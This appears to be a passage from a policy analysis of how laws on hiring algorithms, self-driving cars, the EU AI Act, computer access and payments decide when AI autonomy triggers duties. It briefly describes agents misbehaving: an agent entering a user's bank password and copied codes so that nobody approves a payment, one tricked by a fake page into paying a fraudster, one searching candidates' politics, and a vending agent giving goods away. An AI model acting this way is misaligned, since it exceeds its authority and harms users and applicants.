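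The audit makes it more likely that some of the silence in 2023 was unlawful. The two complaints are a poor guide to how many employers were in breach, because applicants who don't know a tool scored them have no reason to complain. Neither study can show how often employers used nominal human review to stay out of scope, since that would require access to their hiring records. But they show that broad wording can have little effect. Unlike California's rules, Local Law 144 covers some systems even when a human carefully reviews their output, yet employers could treat themselves as exempt from it with little risk of anyone checking.

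### A hiring agent that takes 40 steps

Agents make it harder to tell where a decision is made. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen and rank CVs, hold first interviews by chat, schedule later ones and draft rejection emails. Suppose a retailer asks such an agent to fill one post, and 400 people apply.

In steps 1 to 13 the agent collects and scores the applications. At step 14 it rejects the 340 applicants with the lowest scores. It interviews the other 60 by chat, rejects 50 more at step 31, and ranks the ten who remain. It then checks references and drafts letters. At step 40 it asks a manager to approve an offer to the top-ranked candidate, and the manager clicks "approve".

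Nobody looked at 390 of the rejections, and each one is a decision about a person, though the retailer might describe this as a hiring decision that a human made. The table shows whether each wording would treat these rejections as automated enough to trigger the law, assuming the law otherwise applies to the retailer.

| Wording | The 390 rejected earlier | The ten finalists, if the manager only clicks | The ten finalists, if the manager studies every file |
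|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| UK: no "meaningful human involvement" | Yes | Probably | No |
| California: "substantially replace" | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Yes | Yes | Only if the ranking counts most or overrules the manager |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the ranking affects the choice |

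All five laws cover the early rejections, so the manager's approval makes no difference to 97.5% of the applicants. The GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision. The laws' different wordings lead to different results only for the finalists, and mainly when the manager reviews them thoroughly. Even then, the SCHUFA ruling might bring the ranking under Article 22 if a separate company ran the agent and the retailer almost always hired the agent's first choice.

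The retailer could instead require approval at every step. (The EU AI Act would still cover the agent, because its definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy".) At step 14 the manager might see a box that reads "Reject 340 applicants scoring below 60?" The manager could approve all 340 rejections with one click, and the box would give no reason to doubt any of them. So the log might show 40 approvals even though the manager hadn't reviewed a single applicant. To satisfy California's rules, the manager would have to analyse the scores and other relevant information before approving the rejections.

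An agent also chooses its own steps, so the point at which it rules people out can change from one run to the next. It might score every applicant in one run, then in the next search the applications for "five years' experience" and never open those without the phrase. The search rules out just as many people, even though it doesn't look like a decision. Commenters asked California to exempt "search term software", but the agency refused because a business could use such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. Colorado does list "search" among the activities that are not consequential decisions. The word appears beside advertising and product recommendations, which suggests that legislators had shopping in mind, but a retailer might still try to rely on it.

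Whether a law applies can also depend on the form of the output. New York City's definition requires a simplified output, such as a score, a tag or a ranking. If an agent built on a language model wrote a paragraph about each applicant, the employer could argue that the output is not simplified, even if the manager just follows the paragraph's last sentence. Colorado excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, but not those whose scores, recommendations or other inferences materially influence the outcome. A paragraph that ends "not recommended" would clearly be covered there. If a summary left out an applicant's best job, it would be harder to show that the omission had influenced the manager.

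### How carefully people review

Every exit that depends on human review assumes that reviewers sometimes disagree with the machine. According to the findings in the SCHUFA case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores, though perhaps as a matter of policy rather than inattention. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months using a system that flagged claims for denial. They had reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file.

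Experiments have found similar deference in hiring. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. When the participants had no AI, or one without racial preferences, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants weren't filling real jobs. Real managers might be more careful because they have to work with the person they hire, or less careful if they have many applications to review before a deadline.

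People don't always defer, however. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each case to compare with the score. The retailer's manager has only what the agent selects, unless they open the files. This supports California's condition that reviewers analyse other relevant information as well as the output.

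### Records of time, authority and overrides

Supporters of a review standard can reply that regulators can check a company's description of its reviewers against the records that review leaves. Software can log how long each file was open, which documents the reviewer read, and whether they changed the result. If the manager approved the 340 rejections in ten minutes, the log would record less than two seconds per applicant. Regulators could also check the account permissions to see whether the manager could have reversed a rejection.

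Overrides are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who rarely disagrees may just have a good system. Suppose the agent is wrong about 5% of applicants and a careful manager catches four-fifths of those errors. The manager should then override about 4% of its recommendations. In 500 reviews that is about 20 overrides, so a record with none would be very suspicious. But in 20 reviews, the same manager would have a 44% chance of making no overrides (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). The record would therefore be much stronger evidence about a large employer than about a small one.

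Companies could also manipulate the figures, for example by leaving files open or telling managers to overturn one recommendation in twenty. It is harder to fake a test in which an auditor inserts some recommendations known to be wrong and counts how many the reviewer catches.

Colorado's law instead makes human review a duty. An applicant who is turned down can ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". An employer that provides only a nominal review may have broken this duty, but all its other duties still apply. Under California's rules, by contrast, an employer whose nominal review goes unchallenged avoids every duty that depends on the definition.

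Records are useful only if a company has to keep them and a regulator can demand them. Colorado requires employers that use covered systems to keep records for three years, but its examples are version numbers and change logs and don't include review times or overrides. An employer that believes its system is outside the law may keep nothing. The GDPR is stronger because anyone responsible for processing personal data must be able to demonstrate compliance, whether or not a machine makes the decisions. A European regulator can therefore ask an employer that claims to be outside Article 22 to show that its reviewers really decide. According to Wright and colleagues, Local Law 144 gives New York City's enforcement department no comparable power to investigate on its own initiative. The department therefore depends on complaints from applicants who usually don't know that a tool has scored them.

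## Driving automation levels as an autonomy trigger

Carmakers can stay outside a law on autonomous vehicles by keeping a person in charge, much as employers can stay outside a law on automated decisions by adding a human reviewer. Cars that partly drive themselves are the longest-running practical test of a trigger based on autonomy. California passed a statute on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and its regulators have since had to decide whether it covers a car that steers itself while its owner watches.

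### The six SAE levels

Regulators often describe autonomy with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how a feature divides the driving between the system and a person. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to whatever is on the road, but not choosing the destination.

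| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and can reach a safe stop without help | Can be a passenger |
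| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical human could drive | Can be a passenger |

The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most in law. Two cars could cross the same junction in the same way and still be at different levels, because one maker expects the driver to watch the road and the other doesn't.

SAE says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A feature's level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively establish it. A driver who stops paying attention in a Level 2 car is still its driver, so the car remains at Level 2. But the manufacturer can't choose any level it likes. A feature being developed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise it on the road.

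SAE also describes its levels as technical rather than legal. Lawmakers turned them into a trigger by attaching duties to them.

### California's permits and disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires permits for vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. A manufacturer needs one permit to test with a driver in the seat, another to test without one, and a third to offer the vehicles to the public. The DMV first allowed driverless testing and deployment in April 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026).

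For years, companies testing under these permits also had to report disengagements, meaning every time the autonomous mode switched off, even if the test driver took over only as a precaution. The figures were hard to interpret because a company with cautious drivers on busy streets would look worse than one with relaxed drivers on empty roads.

The California DMV dropped these reports in April 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" (*Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). Companies now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably. The new reports are more relevant to safety, but the company has to judge whether the driver was responding to a failure or just being careful.

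The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must report miles travelled, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Makers of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. That distance alone is weak evidence of safety, since a car that crashed once every 17,000 miles on average would have about a 5% chance of completing it without a crash. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe.

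The California DMV's earlier rules did not apply to driver assistance, because they excluded systems that could not keep driving "without the constant control or active monitoring of a natural person".

### Tesla's letters to the regulator

In 2020 Tesla began a public-road trial of City Streets, part of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) package, which can change lanes and obey traffic signals in towns. If California's DMV had treated the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

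Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla told the DMV in November 2020 that the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or debris, among other things. In December, Tesla wrote that the finished version would also be at Level 2. The Deep Dive quotes Tesla as saying it expected no changes that would "shift the responsibility" for the whole driving task to the system.

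Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was meanwhile predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. When DMV officials asked about this in a call on 9 March 2021, a Tesla engineer told them that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality", according to notes the California DMV (2021) later released. To reach the higher levels, the software would have to drive one or two million miles between interventions. The trial's 824 vehicles had driven about 153,000 miles in total, too few to demonstrate that rate even with no interventions.

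The engineer's figure was Tesla's own, because the SAE scale sets no minimum reliability. It shows how performance and role are connected in practice, because a responsible manufacturer waits until the software is good enough before telling drivers they can stop watching. But the manufacturer decides when that is. In an April 2021 letter to Tesla, the DMV recorded the company's promise to seek permits before operating any feature at Level 3 or higher on public roads.

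The DMV did do its own checks. TechStory's *California regulator revisiting Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta software* quotes a letter in which the department's director said that officials had watched several demonstrations, consulted experts at UC Berkeley and concluded that the system was at Level 2. The director added that the DMV was revisiting that decision after a state senator asked whether the trial endangered the public. The department does not appear to have announced a different classification since.

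### Whether a supervised system belongs at Level 2

Tesla has a good case that it classified the software correctly. Tesla said the system could not handle many ordinary hazards, and the DMV's demonstrations supported this. Classifying it as Level 3 would have implied that drivers could look away, which would have been dangerous. Other carmakers also sell Level 2 systems without permits, so a stricter rule for Tesla alone would have needed some justification.

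These arguments are about what the software could do at the time, and are weaker on what Tesla was designing it to become. If the company was building a car that needed no supervision and asking customers to supervise it in the meantime, those customers were acting as test drivers, and under SAE's rule the feature was already at a higher level. Tesla denied any such plan for City Streets in its letters, but said on its website that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

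Classifying a system's automation level correctly doesn't change other road users' exposure to its software. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that the car's driver assistance was engaged. That doesn't establish that the software caused the crash, but California's permit rules would have treated the Tesla as an ordinary car.

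### The case over the product's names

California eventually acted against Tesla's advertising instead of its lack of permits. The DMV filed accusations in November 2023 and on 16 December 2025 adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge wrote that Tesla was following "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026).

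The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV didn't suspend either licence immediately, but gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) explains that Tesla could comply by dropping the name or by confirming that its cars could operate without active human monitoring. Confirming this would have undermined Tesla's reason for not having permits. Tesla could therefore no longer use the name to suggest that its cars drove themselves while telling the regulator that they didn't.

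Tesla objected that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem, but it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla would keep its licences. The DMV found the names misleading because it considered the cars unable to operate as autonomous vehicles, so the case didn't weaken Tesla's position on permits.

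The software is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

### California's new definition

The April 2026 rules also changed the trigger. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5. The DMV may use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle qualifies, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media. It also removed the old clause excluding driver assistance, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025).

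A manufacturer can no longer keep a system outside the rules just by requiring supervision. If it says publicly that its software will soon drive unsupervised, the DMV could use that as evidence that unsupervised driving is a design goal. Level 2 systems remain outside the rules if they are neither capable of higher automation nor designed for it. As of early December 2026, the DMV did not appear to have applied the new wording to FSD (Supervised).

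Tesla's newest car, the Cybercab, would be much harder to describe as supervised. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that it has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could take over driving. The SAE scale allows for a remote driver, but a Level 2 car without controls would need one watching throughout every trip.

### The federal crash-reporting order

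The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, avoided much of this dispute by including Level 2 systems in its crash-reporting order. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if the driving automation system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

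| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |
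| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | No report | Report the following month in certain circumstances |

Without the 30-second window, companies could avoid reporting a crash if the system returned control to the driver one second before impact. A car at 60 miles per hour travels half a mile in 30 seconds, so the order inevitably includes some crashes that drivers caused after taking over. This is acceptable because the order only requires a report, and NHTSA can investigate the cause afterwards.

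Classification still affects the reporting of minor crashes, and NHTSA acknowledges that companies have reported Level 2 systems as higher-level ones and higher-level systems as Level 2. But a company that wrongly classified its system as Level 2 would still have to report a death. The order also counts a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished version is meant to be one, even when a safety operator is present.

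The crash reports have limits as evidence. A company must report only crashes it has learned about, so one whose cars transmit data automatically may report more than a rival whose cars don't. The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and crash description confidential. The order expires in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

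### Britain's authorisation scheme

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company must also take responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

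Authorisation changes who is liable. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", whom the state generally can't prosecute for the way the car drives. That person must still respond to a request to take over and keeps duties such as insuring the car. An injured person can claim from the insurer under rules that date from 2018, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

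A manufacturer could sell its system as supervised without applying for authorisation. Its customers would then remain legally responsible as drivers. The company could not market the car as self-driving, because the Act makes it an offence to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. A company that wants to market a car as self-driving must therefore accept legal responsibility for the driving. California, by contrast, needed two years of proceedings to stop Tesla from using a misleading name. But the British scheme is untested, because the government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

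### What carries over to software agents

Suppose a law required a permit for any AI agent that acts without human supervision. The developer of the imaginary assistant with a browser and payment tools could add a "stop" button and tell users to watch every step. The software would be otherwise unchanged, but the agent would now be at the equivalent of Level 2. If the law followed SAE's approach, a user who left the agent running unattended would still count as its supervisor.

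California's new wording would make this harder. A regulator could ask whether the developer designed the agent to work unsupervised, and an advertisement promising that it will finish the job while the user sleeps would be good evidence. Lawmakers could also follow NHTSA and require reports of serious incidents whether or not someone was supervising.

Incident reports would be harder to collect for agents, though. A car crash happens at a known time and place, and usually leaves damage that someone notices. An agent might send a customer's file to the wrong company without anyone finding out for months, so a 30-second window would be useless. Regulators would need logs that connect the loss to the agent's earlier actions, and a measure of use to replace miles driven.

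A licensing authority also regulates car sales, so the DMV could threaten Tesla's dealer licence without first proving that its cars were autonomous. Most software developers need no licence to sell an agent.

Supervision is probably a weaker safeguard for agents than for cars. A driver has passed a test, controls one car and may die if they stop watching. Someone using agents may have no training, run ten at once and lose nothing if one harms a stranger.

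## Tool use and acting on a user's behalf

The EU AI Act's heavier duties depend mainly on what an AI agent is for. A developer doesn't take them on just because its agent works unsupervised, whereas a carmaker in California needs a permit if its cars can drive unsupervised. A customer can change what an agent is for after release by connecting it to a new tool.

### Autonomy in the definition, purpose in the duties

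Nannini and colleagues found that the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the Act includes agents. The definition's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for confirmation before each action and one that never asks. The definition also refers to outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and an agent produces such outputs when it sends an email or edits a database.

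But the definition doesn't distinguish agents from other software that uses AI. The imaginary assistant counts as an AI system whether it can only chat or also has a browser and payment tools.

The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, which are of two kinds. The first is AI in products that already need independent safety checks, such as many medical devices. The second is AI that its provider intends for certain uses in the eight areas of Annex III, which include employment, education and essential services such as credit. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and its instructions, sales material and technical documents are among the evidence of what it intends. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

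These duties have not started yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that amendments approved in June 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

If an agent falls outside the high-risk categories, much lighter duties apply, mainly to tell people they are dealing with AI. Nannini and colleagues find that other EU laws don't fill the gap. The General Product Safety Regulation probably doesn't cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does, but it protects systems against attack and doesn't require an agent to be harmless when it works normally. If an office agent emailed a confidential file to the wrong person with no attacker involved, no EU law would have required its developer to test for that kind of harm before release,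 although data protection law might still apply.

### Tools as a sign of systemic risk

The Act's rules on general-purpose models also use feature-based triggers. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate it, test how it responds to attacks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk above a certain amount of training compute, but the Commission can also apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access (point (e)). According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office has confirmed that autonomy and tool access can be decisive.

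The tool criterion is awkward to apply because a company other than the model's developer may have written the software that runs the model's tools. If a developer sells access to its model to a thousand companies, one may connect it to a calendar and another to a power station's controls. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models partly solves this problem. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers that follow the code must test a model's capabilities when it works with tools as part of a larger system. This approach depends on what the model could do with tools, so it is closer to a capability-based trigger.

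A developer can't easily avoid this criterion by removing one tool, since the Commission considers several factors together. But the criterion also gives developers little certainty, because no duty starts automatically when a model gains a browser and the Act doesn't set a threshold for the number of tools.

### An inventory or a moving target

Nannini and colleagues think the existing rules can work if providers start with an inventory. A provider would list everything its agent does outside itself, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, and would then work out which laws apply. They set out nine types of agent in this way, including these two:

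| Agent | What it does | What it connects to | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews, drafts rejections | Applicant database, calendar, email | High-risk duties under the AI Act; GDPR rules on automated decisions |
| Personal assistant | Drafts and sorts email, schedules meetings, books travel, summarises documents | Email, calendar, travel services, documents | Transparency under the AI Act; GDPR; Cyber Resilience Act for some home assistants |

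The inventory also reveals duties a provider might miss by looking only at the AI Act. For example, an agent that reads someone's inbox processes private communications, so it also comes under the EU's ePrivacy Directive.

Gardhouse and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that the Act regulates models and systems as fixed artefacts and assumes their risks can be identified before release. But an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change after release. When they do, "heightened risks are not met with heightened regulatory obligations".

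One of their examples is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a test in one office may reveal little about how the same system will perform in another.

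The two papers agree that an agent's internal design is a poor guide to its risk. They differ on whether a provider can know enough about the agent's uses for the Act's categories to work.

### An office agent and a recruitment database

Suppose a developer sells a general office agent for email, calendars and documents. One customer installs a connector, a small program that lets the agent use the customer's database of job applicants. A manager then asks the agent to pick the ten best candidates for a warehouse job. The agent has now moved from the second row of the table to the first, even though the developer has changed nothing.

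An inventory made after the customer installed the connector would classify the agent correctly, because it would include a new database, a new group of affected people and a use listed in Annex III. An inventory made before release would include none of these. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise developers of general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses, both in their contracts and by technical means, or to design for the strictest duties they can foresee. The second option would be expensive for a developer whose customers mostly use the agent for meeting notes.

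Gardhouse and colleagues describe the problem well, but their claim that heavier duties don't follow is too strong for this case. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The customer would have to meet the high-risk requirements, and would probably struggle because it didn't build the agent and can't inspect the model. It might not realise that a request about a warehouse job had made it an AI provider.

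The 2026 amendments require the original provider to give such a customer technical documents and access for testing, and to disclose known limitations and failures. But the provider has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines make this exclusion even more valuable. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. So if the developer's instructions explained how to connect the agent to "any company database", the agent might be high-risk from release, even for customers who never used it for hiring.

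However, a developer that writes a consistent exclusion avoids the high-risk duties and probably also the duty to help customers who ignore the exclusion. The warehouse company would then have all of a provider's duties and no right to the developer's help.

A technical block would protect applicants better than a contract term. Nannini and colleagues stress that an instruction in a model's prompt is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The software has to withhold the tool itself. Even then, the manager could export the applicants' data to a spreadsheet and ask the agent to rank the rows with the document tools it already had. A law triggered by the recruitment connector would not cover ranking in the spreadsheet, but the Act's purpose-based trigger covers ranking by either method.

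### Who supplies a tool that the customer installs

Four parties helped to produce the ranking of candidates, and the Act treats them differently.

| Party | What it contributed | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | A model that can request tools | Has the duties for general-purpose models, with or without the connector |
| Agent maker | The software that runs tools and accepts connectors | Provider of the office agent, which is high-risk only if its intended purpose is |
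| Connector maker | The link to the applicant database | Usually not a provider of a model or a system |
| Customer | The installation and the request | A "deployer" at first, and a provider once it changes the agent's purpose |

The connector maker has the fewest duties, although a mistake in the connector could do serious harm. If the connector dropped every applicant whose name contains an accented letter, the agent would never see those people, and no test of the model would reveal the fault. Gardhouse and colleagues consider outside toolmakers perhaps the hardest part of the problem of divided responsibility. The Act mostly leaves providers of high-risk systems to obtain information from their suppliers by contract. It also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from that requirement, so a volunteer who published the connector online would owe the customer nothing under this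 rule.

In this example the customer most clearly supplied the feature, because it chose the database and asked for the ranking. The answer would be different if the agent maker offered the connector in its own online store under the heading "Hiring". Sales material is evidence of intended purpose, so the maker could hardly deny that it intended the agent for recruitment. An agent maker that runs a store of connectors therefore takes on a legal risk that it might avoid by giving customers a blank box where they can add any connector.

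The agent maker is also best placed to notice the change because its software has to load each connector. It could warn the customer that connecting to an applicant database may make the agent high-risk, but the rules on changed purpose don't expressly require such a warning.

The Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional activities. If a parent installed a connector at home and had an agent use it to compare three babysitters, the parent would not have the duties of an employer that deploys a recruitment system.

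### When a new tool is a substantial modification

Even when an agent is already high-risk, a new tool may require a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) treats a change after release as a "substantial modification" if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its original conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

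Suppose a company sells an agent specifically for recruitment. It has tested the agent with a calendar and a video-interview tool and documented both. If a customer switches on the video tool a year later, that isn't a substantial modification, because the company planned for it. Nannini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any agent that chooses from a documented catalogue of tools, provided the original assessment covered the resulting behaviour and risks.

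If the assessment assumed that a recruiter would approve each rejection, and the company then adds a tool that sends rejections without approval, the change is probably substantial because it affects human oversight. The company couldn't easily avoid this by writing "any tool" in its original documents, because it would have named the possibility without assessing its risks.

The office agent is different because it wasn't high-risk, so it never had a conformity assessment to compare the change with. The better question is whether the customer changed the agent's intended purpose.

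The hardest cases arise when an agent uses its existing tools in new ways. The recruitment agent might begin using its web search to look up candidates' social media posts, and then mention their holidays and politics in its reports. Nobody would have assessed this combination of approved tools. EU guidance on product law was written for separate events, such as a software update, and doesn't clearly cover behaviour that shifts gradually. Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping dated records of an agent's tools, memory and policies, and monitoring its behaviour for departures from what the provider assessed.

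They also conclude that providers who can't trace such drift in their high-risk agents cannot currently place them on the EU market. That conclusion is premature, since the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It may be right then, but a provider could reduce the problem by giving its agent a short, fixed list of tools and narrow permissions.

### Who accesses a website when an agent shops

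Gardhouse and colleagues suggest relying more on laws that already govern the places where agents act, such as contract, tort and financial law. Many of these laws assume that a person is using the computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, for example, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

Amazon relied on this statute when it sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, view products and start a purchase. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user to get around technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

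On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, relying on *Power Ventures*. In that 2016 case, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company broke the law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given permission. Under the same rule, a customer's consent would not be enough for an AI agent to keep using a website that objects.

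The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the issue as one of first impression, meaning that there was no precedent directly on it. The court's reasoning, as set out by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, and in a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), was roughly this:

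1. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation.
2. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. The assistant works on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon through their own computer, and Perplexity does not.

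The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using agents. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for largely the same reasons.

The last step is the most debatable. A user may only type "buy toothpaste", after which Perplexity's servers guide the assistant through the site. The description of the user as the one accessing Amazon is natural when they click each link, but less so when software selects 30 pages they never see. The ruling also seems to depend on where the browser runs. If Perplexity ran it on its own servers, the customer's purchase would be the same, but Amazon could argue that Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep the browser on the customer's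 machine, although this makes no difference to most of Amazon's complaints.

In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do to help their users. He suggests that the company could, at some undefined point, become the one that legally acts. He compares the case with a 2007 dispute in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets.

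The court limited its ruling to computer access on the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case continues in the district court.

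Amazon has since turned to contract law. The Ninth Circuit had noted that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how the assistant reaches Amazon's site, it could undermine the factual basis of the ruling.

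A day earlier, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaching Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see passwords or payment methods.

A contract can cover agents even if no court has decided what "access" means, and Amazon can revise its terms whenever agents change. But Amazon writes those terms to protect its own business, including its advertising, and customers rarely read them. Goldman warns that people could face significant legal risk if they had to check whether every website allowed their software.

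### Payments without a person at the checkout

Payment law also assumes that a person approves each purchase. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK rules based on it, a bank must usually check two of three things before an online payment: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. It must also link the approval to a particular amount and payee. Exceptions include some small or recurring payments.

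Suppose the assistant is booking dinner and the restaurant requires a £120 deposit. If the bank shows the amount and the restaurant's name on the user's phone, and the user approves with a fingerprint, the rules work as intended because a person has checked the payment the assistant arranged.

Now suppose the user has given the agent their banking password and access to their text messages. The agent can enter the password and copy the bank's code from a text. The bank receives two correct answers, but nobody has looked at the amount or the payee. The user has done even less than the manager who approves 340 rejections with one click, because they haven't clicked to approve the payment.

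The difference matters if the restaurant's page was fake. A bank must normally refund a payment the customer didn't authorise, although a customer who was grossly negligent with their password can lose that protection. The user told the agent to book a table but never agreed to pay a fraudster. A court could treat the original instruction as consent to the agent's payments, or require consent to the actual payee and amount.

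Britain also has a scheme designed to reimburse consumers whom fraudsters trick into making certain bank transfers, but in this example the fraudster deceived only the agent. The user could argue that deceiving their agent amounts to deceiving them, but the scheme's wording fits a person who reads a false message much better than a person whose software reads it.

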